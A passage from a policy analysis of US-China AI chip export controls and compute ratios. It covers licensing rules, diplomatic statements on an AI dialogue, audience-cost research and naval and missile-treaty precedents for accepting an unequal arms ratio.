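| Chinese-made chips | 0 | 0.5 million units | – |
| Total | 5 million units | 1 million units | 5:1 |

The 2:1 limit on one chip is compatible with a total ratio of 5:1, or of 10:1 if China makes nothing itself. Suppose that a year later Americans have bought another million of the newer chip and China has made another half a million units. The totals are then 9 million and 1.5 million, a ratio of 6:1, although the exporter has kept to the same 50% limit. A Chinese negotiator who cited the rule as proof that Washington accepts a total ratio of 2:1 would be misreading it.

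BIS wrote that the conditions are intended to ensure that the destination's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States" in a way that harms national security. Read literally, that test would allow a ratio of 1.1:1. It is the weakest standard in any American text on chips, and a president who wanted to sign an agreement at a low ratio could quote it. But one clause in the preamble to a licensing rule is a weak basis for a treaty, and BIS also wrote in the same document of the need to maintain American "technological superiority".

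Other conditions may limit sales more than the 50% cap does. Exports must not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make chips of the same or a newer generation for American users. When chips are scarce, these two conditions could reduce China's allowance to almost nothing. Buyers must not be military users and must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Exporters must also send every shipment to an independent American laboratory, which can test a sample.

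The testing also helps Washington raise revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Washington can't charge 25% on chips leaving for China. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) reports that Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips the day before the rule took effect, and that shipments to China from other countries remain subject to a presumption of denial. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States on its way to China, and the duty apparently applies when it enters the US.

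Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the policy in a BIS press release. He said that controls should evolve with technology and that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". This is an argument for selling some chips, but it would support a limit of 30% as well as one of 80%.

### How many chips has China been allowed to buy?

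Congress published the first detailed figures in November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the export control law to release confidential licence records. The records cover December 2025 to May 2026 and show that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

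If all the approved chips were H200s, they would provide about as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 output. The 50% limit would require Nvidia to have shipped nearly 1.8 million H200s for use in the United States. Approving all 3.4 million chips that companies requested would have required 6.8 million such shipments, equivalent to close to half of all the AI compute in the United States at the end of 2025. The real figures must differ somewhat because the records also cover AMD's chips, but the limit would probably have ruled out many of the requests even if officials had wanted to grant them.

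The approvals also overstate what China has received. The records are marked "Approved, not shipped" and don't confirm any deliveries (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

Mast's committee objected mainly to the buyers. It noted that Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and it accused Nvidia of seeking to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some sales. Being on the list does not by itself prevent a company from buying chips, because the export rules define military users separately. But a rule that excludes military users is hard to defend in public when the Pentagon lists two of the largest approved customers as Chinese military companies.

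Members of Congress have proposed several remedies, including bills to let Congress review licences for China, make Commerce track exported chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. In a letter to Commerce on 12 November, senators cited estimates that China's best AI is six to nine months behind America's. A lead measured in months, like Lutnick's ranking, can't be converted into a compute ratio without further assumptions.

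### Chips that China rents

Until November 2026, US rules let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad that they couldn't buy. A Chinese company needed a licence to import the chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian-owned data centre could import them without one and rent them to that company. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, spent billions of dollars on Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology firms, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia*. American officials suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

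The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a "significant volume" of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, counted across all the sites an operator has linked together. That is about 760 H100s. The threshold is not an absolute cap, because officials will review licence applications case by case.

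The largest American site has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, so 760 is very few by current standards, but it is still enough for useful work. DeepSeek reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, which 760 chips could have completed in about five months. A Chinese company could therefore repeat a good 2024 training run while staying below the threshold, but not a leading 2026 run. Dividing the work among many small sites would help more with answering users' questions than with training, because training needs chips that constantly exchange data. If Chinese firms rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, as one estimate suggests, they would need about 1,300 unconnected data centres to keep each one below the threshold.

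Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, because it doesn't consider them a comparable threat. It also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, though American companies can be exempt if the exporter files reports. In the same document, BIS removed the Diffusion Rule from its regulations and noted that nobody had enforced it.

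BIS called the new control "a logical extension" of the existing ones, since sellers already needed a licence to sell the same chips to the same companies. That is a good argument for having a control, but it doesn't explain why BIS chose 12 million. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider challenging the threshold in their comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January.

Officials in the administration disagreed publicly about the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused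 Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed. According to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China and said he understood both sides.

If Trump was right about Lutnick's motive, the timing of chip controls depends partly on relations with Beijing. Trump's position also seems to be changing. On 20 November, a day after the rule took effect, he said the United States was not letting data centres go abroad, because "China will take all of them". He promised "tremendous penalties" but gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Taken literally, this policy would be far stricter than anything BIS has published and would contradict the administration's policy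 of exporting American AI to its allies.

### Does Beijing want the chips?

China's government condemns American limits on chips and has discouraged its own companies from buying the chips Washington allows. It called the November controls "economic coercion". The Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures, and Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

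However, China hesitated when the US offered it the H200. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes a headline in which David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that China was "rejecting" the chip and outfoxing the American strategy. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials reportedly told import agents that the H200 was not allowed in, but later that month the government reportedly let a few large companies order some.

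The two positions can be reconciled. Huawei needs customers in order to improve its chips and software, and it would lose many of them if Chinese companies could freely buy something better. But Chinese AI developers are short of compute now. Letting a few large companies import a limited number of H200s helps the developers while keeping most of the market for Huawei. Renting chips abroad suits Beijing better, because it gives Chinese developers compute without filling Chinese data centres with American hardware. That may be why Beijing reacted sharply to the November rule after showing little interest in the H200.

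Beijing's reluctance also weakens Lutnick's argument for selling, since a government that rations American chips is unlikely to let its companies become addicted to them. It matters for a compute cap too, because an American offer to sell China enough chips to reach a ratio of, say, 5:1 would bring the ratio down only if Beijing let its companies buy them. Chinese officials might prefer a somewhat worse ratio that they could maintain with their own chips.

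## What have the two governments said to each other about AI?

The US government sets its export rules alone, but it has talked directly with China about AI since May 2024. In 2026, Trump and Xi met three times with AI on the agenda. No public account of these meetings, American or Chinese, appears to mention a compute cap, a national quota or a ratio, though the leaders may have discussed such limits in private. In public, they have agreed to keep talking, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to use a few shared phrases. A Chinese negotiator could read one of those phrases as a claim to parity.

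### Talks under Biden

Biden and Xi agreed at their November 2023 meeting in California to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and diplomats usually use "candid" to mean that the two sides disagreed. The talks produced no joint statement and no agreement on projects or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

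In August 2024 Sullivan went to Beijing, where the two sides agreed to hold a second round of talks. According to the Chinese account of the visit, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, he accepted that the two countries "should treat each other equally" and that competition should be healthy and fair. Two years earlier he had said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, and he had not withdrawn that statement. If the Chinese paraphrase is accurate, he saw no conflict between treating China as an equal and staying as far ahead of it as possible. The second round did not take place before Biden left office.

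Biden and Xi reached their one substantive agreement on AI in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the agreement, so neither can easily deny it. It required little of either government, since neither had said it wanted a machine to make that decision, and it included no inspections or limits on hardware. It does not rule out AI in the systems that detect an attack or advise a commander. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and suggests looking for red lines that both sides could accept.

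### Beijing and Washington, May and September 2026

Xi opened the Beijing summit in May by telling Trump that the two countries "should be partners not rivals", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, the official American summary, covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but doesn't mention AI. Two days later Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House wrote its summary to advertise benefits for American workers, farmers and industry, so the omission doesn't mean that Washington disagreed.

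Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, linked China's own interest in the talks to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities. Chinese officials first treated Mythos as hype or as a pretext for shutting China out, but then began to worry that American firms would keep such models from China while Chinese networks remained exposed to them.

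Reuters reported in early September that the first talks would cover only AI (Chen, 2026, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*), but AI shared the agenda with tariffs. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative in New York on 20 September. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). These officials would be well placed to trade compute for something else, and there is a precedent. In July 2025 Lutnick said that the return of H20 sales was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and Bessent described the H20 as a negotiating chip in that year's trade talks.

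At the White House four days later, Xi said that China and the United States were both major AI powers, which competed but had even more scope to cooperate. He said each should make the most of its own strengths "instead of guarding against each other" (而不是相互设防), according to Xinhua's Chinese readout. This was presumably a very mild reference to export controls. In the same readout, Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese readout does not include that remark.

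The two governments then published separate lists of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI side by side. The White House announced that the countries had "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would next meet "by" November, while the Chinese government announced an agreement on establishing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", which would next meet "in" November. Both said the dialogue would cover risks and benefits, and both announced a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) notes that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. Beijing's list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not include an agreement on the name and uses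 "AI" throughout.

The disagreement over the name is trivial, but it shows how loosely the two texts correspond. Nobody has defined an incident either. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of event would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Without an agreed definition of an incident, the two governments are a long way from agreeing on what counts as a chip.

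### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American explanation of how the US could talk to China about AI while trying to beat it. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He warned against illusions about their differences and said that competition would continue.

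In the speech, Bessent described how "two nations can reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". This implies that China is a leader too, which is more generous than earlier American texts and hard to reconcile with the "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance sought in the AI Action Plan. But he was speaking at an anniversary dinner attended by the Chinese ambassador, and he did not suggest that the United States should slow down or share its chips. He described reducing risk as better testing and faster warnings, which both countries could have at any compute ratio.

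Phoenix TV's Chinese-language report on the dinner, *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), covers Bessent's hopes for a risk channel and shared testing standards but leaves out his warning about illusions.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day Washington's new rule on rented chips took effect and Trump promised APEC leaders that he would block global regulation of AI. According to Xinhua's readout, Xi called for both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. In Xinhua's paraphrase, Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and 超级智能 ("super intelligence"). Xinhua kept Trump's term but used 人工智能, the usual Chinese for AI, in Xi's remarks. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

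The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese readout doesn't mention military decisions, so the public evidence for this agreement is Bessent's word. Xi's general remark about human control is consistent with it but doesn't confirm it.

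Bessent also described the understanding in more than one way. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would include a drone choosing a target. He then spoke of "major military actions" and of launching a "major military operation", which might not include that choice. Without a text, nobody can tell which version the presidents had in mind.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
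|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Strategic stability based on "fairness and reciprocity"; nothing on AI in the fact sheet | A government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", channel for SI incidents, agreement on the term "SI" | "AI Dialogue", channel for AI incidents, nothing on the term |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI under human control; an action plan for the relationship; nothing on military decisions |

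### What do "strategic stability" and *duideng* imply about amounts?

"Strategic stability" comes from nuclear arms control, where it means a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. The United States and the Soviet Union used the term in a joint statement in 1990, and a year later they signed the START treaty, which allowed each of them 6,000 warheads. A Chinese negotiator could cite that history to argue for equal limits, although strategic stability doesn't require equal numbers, because a small arsenal like China's can still deter a much larger one.

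In 2026 the two governments applied the term "stability" to their whole relationship. Xi explained it at the White House as cooperation first, competition "within measure" (竞争有度), manageable differences and a prospect of peace. Of the agreed language and its official explanations, "competition within measure" comes closest to supporting a compute cap, because a cap is one way to limit competition. That is an inference, since Xi did not specify the limits or mention compute. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* argues that he was mainly trying to extend the trade truce, forestall new tariffs and export controls, and buy time. If so, stability means that neither government introduces new restrictions, and the compute ratio would probably keep rising under the present rules.

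The word 对等 (*duideng*) can mean reciprocity, as when one country expels three diplomats and the other expels three in return, or parity, as when two parties meet at equal rank. Beijing's formula bases the relationship on "respect, fairness and *duideng*". If *duideng* means parity here, China could argue that Trump has already accepted a principle that points to a compute ratio of 1:1.

The origin of the formula is evidence against this. The White House wrote in May that the relationship would rest on "fairness and reciprocity". According to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, the presidents expanded the formula in September to stress respect, fairness and *duideng*. China therefore seems to have taken two American words and put "respect" in front of them. Trump had complained for years that trade with China was not reciprocal, and Chinese media also use *duideng* to translate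 his "reciprocal tariffs" of 2025 (对等关税). Xinhua's English version of the formula uses "reciprocity", not "parity". The White House put "Fair and Reciprocal Relationship" in the title of its September fact sheet, so American officials evidently regard the phrase as theirs.

Chinese scholars have explained *duideng* in slightly different ways. In a state radio report carried by *China Youth Daily*'s website, Diao Daming of Renmin University said it was about balancing rights and duties, so that one side does not enjoy all the rights while the other bears all the duties. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that respect was the attitude, fairness the method and *duideng* the result. Rights and duties could be balanced even if holdings were very unequal. An equal "result" is closer to parity, but Wu was describing the relationship in general.

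The two governments have attached a number to the word *duideng* in one case. They agreed on a *duideng* tariff reduction covering about $30 billion of goods in each direction, a ratio of exactly 1:1. Only the concessions are equal. The United States imports roughly three times as much from China as it sells there, and the tariff cuts were never meant to make those totals equal.

The same distinction would matter a great deal for compute. Suppose the United States has 14 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million, close to the estimates for the end of 2025.

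| What the two sides do equally | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 14 million | 2 million | 7:1 |
| Each gives up 1 million | 13 million | 1 million | 13:1 |
| Each gives up 10% | 12.6 million | 1.8 million | 7:1 |
| Each adds 5 million | 19 million | 7 million | 2.7:1 |
| Each holds the same amount | 8 million | 8 million | 1:1 |

Every row after the first is reciprocal in some sense. Equal cuts, which most resemble the tariff deal, would severely harm China, while equal additions would more than halve the American lead. The shared phrase therefore doesn't determine a ratio, though each side could use it to defend the version it preferred.

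American officials should still be careful with the word "balance". Trump said in Shenzhen that the Board of Trade, which the two countries set up after the May summit, had brought "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent had likewise spoken in New York of "balance and reciprocity". Both were talking about trade, where the imbalance favours China, but the imbalance in compute heavily favours America. A Chinese negotiator could ask why Washington objects to the trade imbalance while defending its lead in compute.

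### Did either side soften its doctrine?

Both governments softened their tone, but neither seems to have given up a position. Trump agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel while insisting on American leadership. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also insisted that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". Separating safety from competition lets Washington cooperate on safety without reconsidering how large its lead should be. A compute cap would end that separation because it would limit the means of competing.

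China changed its message mostly by leaving things out. Its public accounts of the September and November meetings don't repeat the claim that all countries have equal rights to develop AI, or complain directly about chip controls as its delegation did in Geneva. Xi and Guo spoke instead of two AI powers. But Guo restated the wider position when a reporter asked on 28 September whether talks with Washington were enough to govern AI worldwide. He said that the UN should remain the main channel and that governance should be fair and equitable, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

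Calling China one of the world's two leading AI powers would make it hard for Beijing to ask for a developing country's exemptions, but would strengthen its case for a share of compute close to America's. Beijing would have no obvious reason to offer Brazil or Indonesia the same share. This, too, is an inference, since no Chinese official has used this description to claim a share of compute.

Edelman, interviewed for Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), said the dialogue rested on mutual interest rather than trust. That may be enough for the two sides to exchange warnings, but a cap on compute would require much more. Each side would have to believe the other's count of its chips, and at least one would have to accept less compute than it could otherwise obtain.

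People outside government disagree about whether the talks should cover compute. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, quoted in Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*, thinks Washington should consider loosening its export controls in exchange for a safety pact. That would resemble the H20 bargain of 2025, with safety commitments in place of rare earths. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want export controls excluded from the talks. They favour a modest exchange of technical practices over an arms-control-style deal, and advise both countries to pair senior officials with real technical experts, which they think the Geneva talks lacked. The public record so far is much closer to their proposal than to Mallaby's.

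The two leaders' next opportunity to talk is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump said Xi would attend. They already have unresolved issues to discuss there, including the $30 billion tariff cut and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

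## How far does a declared position bind a government?

If Trump and Xi negotiated a compute cap, their earlier declarations would limit what they could accept only if going back on them did political damage. Political scientists call the domestic part of that damage an audience cost. The standard model is in Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Two leaders confront each other in public, and at any point either can raise the stakes, give way or go to war. A leader who gives way loses standing at home, and loses more the longer the confrontation has lasted. A leader who never meant to fight will avoid risking that loss, so one who keeps escalating is probably serious. Fearon concluded that the side whose leader would lose more at home by backing down, usually a democracy, is less likely to do so.

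The model fits a compute negotiation imperfectly. Dominance is an aim rather than a threat, and there is no particular day on which the public would see that Trump had failed to achieve it. The closest thing to such a day would be the signing of a treaty with a number in it, because critics could then compare that number with the stated aim of dominance.

The model itself is also open to doubt. Clear examples of it are hard to find in real crises since 1945. Leaders seldom make unambiguous threats, since they want to keep their options open. Voters seem to care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech. Retreat can also hurt a leader who never promised anything, if the public thinks it damages national honour.

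These doubts affect what anyone can infer from doctrine. Suppose a president who has promised dominance refuses a cap at 3:1. The promise may have made accepting the cap too politically damaging, or the president may believe that America needs a bigger lead and have made the promise for that reason. An analyst could predict the refusal from doctrine in both cases, but in the second, a president who changed their mind could drop the doctrine without much political damage.

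### What the experiments found

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested for audience costs by giving more than a thousand American adults a scenario in which a country invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to send troops but didn't. Because the United States stayed out in both versions, any difference in approval came from the empty threat. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the threat, and the difference was larger if the president had escalated further before backing down.

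That is a substantial penalty, but a leader would weigh it against the alternatives. Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* points out that Tomz did not compare the consequences of backing down with those of going to war. A president considering a compute cap would similarly weigh the embarrassment of breaking a promise against the consequences of having no agreement.

A president may also be able to reduce the penalty for a reversal by explaining it. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) told some of their American respondents that the president had changed course because of new information, which substantially reduced the penalty. The president's party made little difference. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, based on a survey during the 2016 presidential transition, also found that Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for an empty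 threat. However, Trump had no record in office at the time. His administration has since banned chip sales to China and then allowed them within months, while still promising dominance.

The direction of the reversal may matter too. Levy and colleagues (2015) also found a penalty when a president promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it, in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*. But *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), which repeated the experiment in 2021, found a penalty only for breaking a promise to act. By analogy, Trump might face a smaller penalty for joining an agreement after vowing to block global rules than for giving up a lead he had promised to protect. The analogy is loose, since respondents were judging decisions about troops, and signing a cap could look like both reversals at once.

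*Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012) is closer to the case of a compute treaty because it deals with international trade agreements. Americans with firm views on trade judged the policy itself, and a broken agreement mattered mainly to people without firm views. Few voters are likely to have a view on compute ratios, so a charge of inconsistency might sway them if they noticed the subject. Members of Congress who follow chip exports closely would probably object to the ratio whatever the president had said before.

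### Chinese respondents

A one-party state can face audience costs too. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government didn't carry out.

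Most Chinese statements on AI are closer to bluster than to explicit threats. After Washington restricted rented chips in November 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman promised to "do what is necessary", which does not commit Beijing to any specific action. The claim to equal rights is also vague. If these findings carry over to AI, Xi could accept an unequal compute ratio without seeming to break an explicit promise, though he might still be criticised for accepting too little.

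In a 2015 survey experiment for *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Quek and Johnston presented people in China with a hypothetical conflict with Japan and varied how the government justified backing down. Backing down appeared to be more acceptable when the government used economic sanctions instead of force, invoked China's peaceful identity, cited the cost of war to the economy, or accepted UN mediation. Weiss and Dafoe found that respondents also approved of restraint more when the government linked it to future success or reminded them of past injustice by foreign powers.

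The last column of this table contains inferences about how a leader might adapt some of these justifications to a compute cap. Nobody has tested the justifications on that subject.

| Justification | Respondents | Possible version for a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| New information | American | The latest models are more dangerous than we expected |
| Economic pressure instead of force | Chinese | We can still restrict exports of the metals used in chips |
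| Peaceful identity | Chinese | China has never sought dominance |
| Cost to development | Chinese | An unlimited race would waste money that the economy needs |
| UN mediation | Chinese | We accepted the UN's proposal, not Washington's |
| Future success | Chinese | The cap gives our chip industry time to catch up |

Two of these would meet opposition in Washington. Trump would probably reject a number proposed by the UN, since he has vowed to block "globalist" regulation. If Xi told the Chinese public that a cap would give China time to catch up, American opponents of the treaty would quote him to argue against it.

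American rhetoric can also make it harder for Beijing to make concessions. Quek and Johnston found that US military threats may make the Chinese public more hostile and prevent de-escalation. Trager's *A Preference for War* reports that bellicose statements by foreign leaders make a compromise look imposed from outside. It also reports that leaders are sometimes most popular when they split a disputed good 50-50. So talk of American dominance could make an unequal ratio harder for Xi to accept, even if Trump could drop the word with little political damage to himself.

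How much this matters in China depends on what the public hears. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs require a free press, because otherwise people can't reliably learn that their leader has failed abroad. Chinese censors could play down an unfavourable ratio, though they would struggle to hide a number that the American government had published. The government can also choose to let the public constrain it. Weiss (2013) argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that anti-foreign protests are risky, and damaging to repress, so allowing them signals that the government would find it hard to compromise. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that Beijing often says popular nationalism limits its options, despite its extensive means of controlling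 opinion. American negotiators would therefore have reason to be sceptical if their Chinese counterparts said that the public would never accept a 5:1 ratio.

### Japan accepts 60 per cent, 1922

Governments have twice had to defend an unequal arms ratio that conflicted with a declared standard. The first case began in November 1921, when the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan limit their battleships and battle cruisers to a ratio of 5:5:3. The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a US-to-Japan ratio of about 1.7:1.

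Japan's navy had long insisted on 70% of American strength, a ratio of about 1.4:1. Japanese planners believed that an American fleet needed an advantage of at least 1.5:1 to cross the Pacific and win, according to Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). That threshold lay in the narrow gap between the Japanese demand and the American proposal.

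Hughes refused to discuss what Japan needed because he thought any argument based on national needs would restart the naval race. He told his ambassador in Tokyo that the United States had taken the navies as they were rather than choosing a ratio for Japan, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan*. By his count, which included partly built ships, the true ratio was nearer 10:5, so he considered 10:6 generous. An American negotiator could defend freezing today's compute ratio in the same way.

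Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, wanted an agreement because he knew Japan couldn't afford the race. But he worried about public opinion. If he accepted 60%, he asked Hughes, "by what arguments could he justify it to his own people?" The minutes, quoted in Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, show that he asked for help with this. He wanted the United States to stop adding to its fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. He also wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the American plan would have scrapped.

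He got the ship and most of the freeze he wanted, though Hawaii was exempt. He could now argue that 60% was enough to defend Japan's home waters, because an American fleet without strong bases in the western Pacific would have to fight far from its supplies and repair yards. The Americans gave up little by agreeing to the freeze. At the 1936 meeting that Pell recorded, an American admiral said that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and a general called them indefensible. A compute negotiation would also benefit from a concession that one side loses little by making and the other can easily present at home.

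The argument did not persuade everyone in Japan. A December 1921 newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand describes the Japanese press attacking the delegates for not insisting on 70%, and pamphlets titled "Punish America". Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, believed that a sovereign nation was entitled to parity and that 70% was already a concession. Asada writes that on the day Japan accepted the ratio, Kato shouted in tears that war with America had begun. In February 1923 Japan adopted a defence policy that treated such a war as inevitable. But in 1928 a navy committee still judged the treaty advantageous on the whole, partly because Japan could not outbuild the United States.

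The dispute became much more dangerous after the navy publicised the ratio it wanted. Kato Kanji thought Japan had done badly at the Washington conference because the public had not supported its negotiators. Before the London conference of 1930, which dealt with cruisers and other smaller ships, he and his allies campaigned openly for 70%. Asada writes that this left Wakatsuki Reijiro, the chief delegate, little room to negotiate. Wakatsuki got 69.75% overall but only 60% in heavy cruisers, the category the navy cared about most. The agreement split the navy, and in November a nationalist shot the prime minister, who died the following year. The Japanese case is a good reason for Washington and Beijing not to publish a compute ratio they would insist on.

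The public defence of the 1922 ratio lasted almost 13 years. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which therefore expired at the end of 1936. Japan's Foreign Office said the unequal limits no longer protected the country because of developments in warships, aircraft and other weapons, according to a report archived by Papers Past. It wanted a common upper limit for all navies instead of ratios. The US State Department asked in reply whether disarmament could rest on "equality of armament rather than on the principle of equality of security".

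Japan also had political reasons for leaving. It had seized Manchuria in 1931, and its politics had become much more nationalist. But an argument based on technology would become outdated much sooner for compute than for battleships. Nvidia took about two years to go from the H100 to the B200, which has 2.3 times the processing performance.

### Washington accepts fewer missiles, 1972

In the second case, the United States had the smaller number. Nixon had campaigned in 1968 on restoring clear military superiority over the Soviet Union, but a week after taking office he made "sufficiency" his goal. In May 1972 he signed the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze both countries' launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Soviet Union could keep 1,618 launchers on land, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, and have up to 950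 on submarines if it retired older launchers. The totals below include that trade and a smaller American one. The bomber figures come from Kissinger's office's *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972).

| | United States | Soviet Union | US-to-Soviet ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers, limited by the agreement | 1,710 | 2,358 | 1:1.4 |
| Heavy bombers, outside the agreement | about 450 | about 190 | 2.4:1 |
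| Total | about 2,160 | about 2,548 | 1:1.2 |

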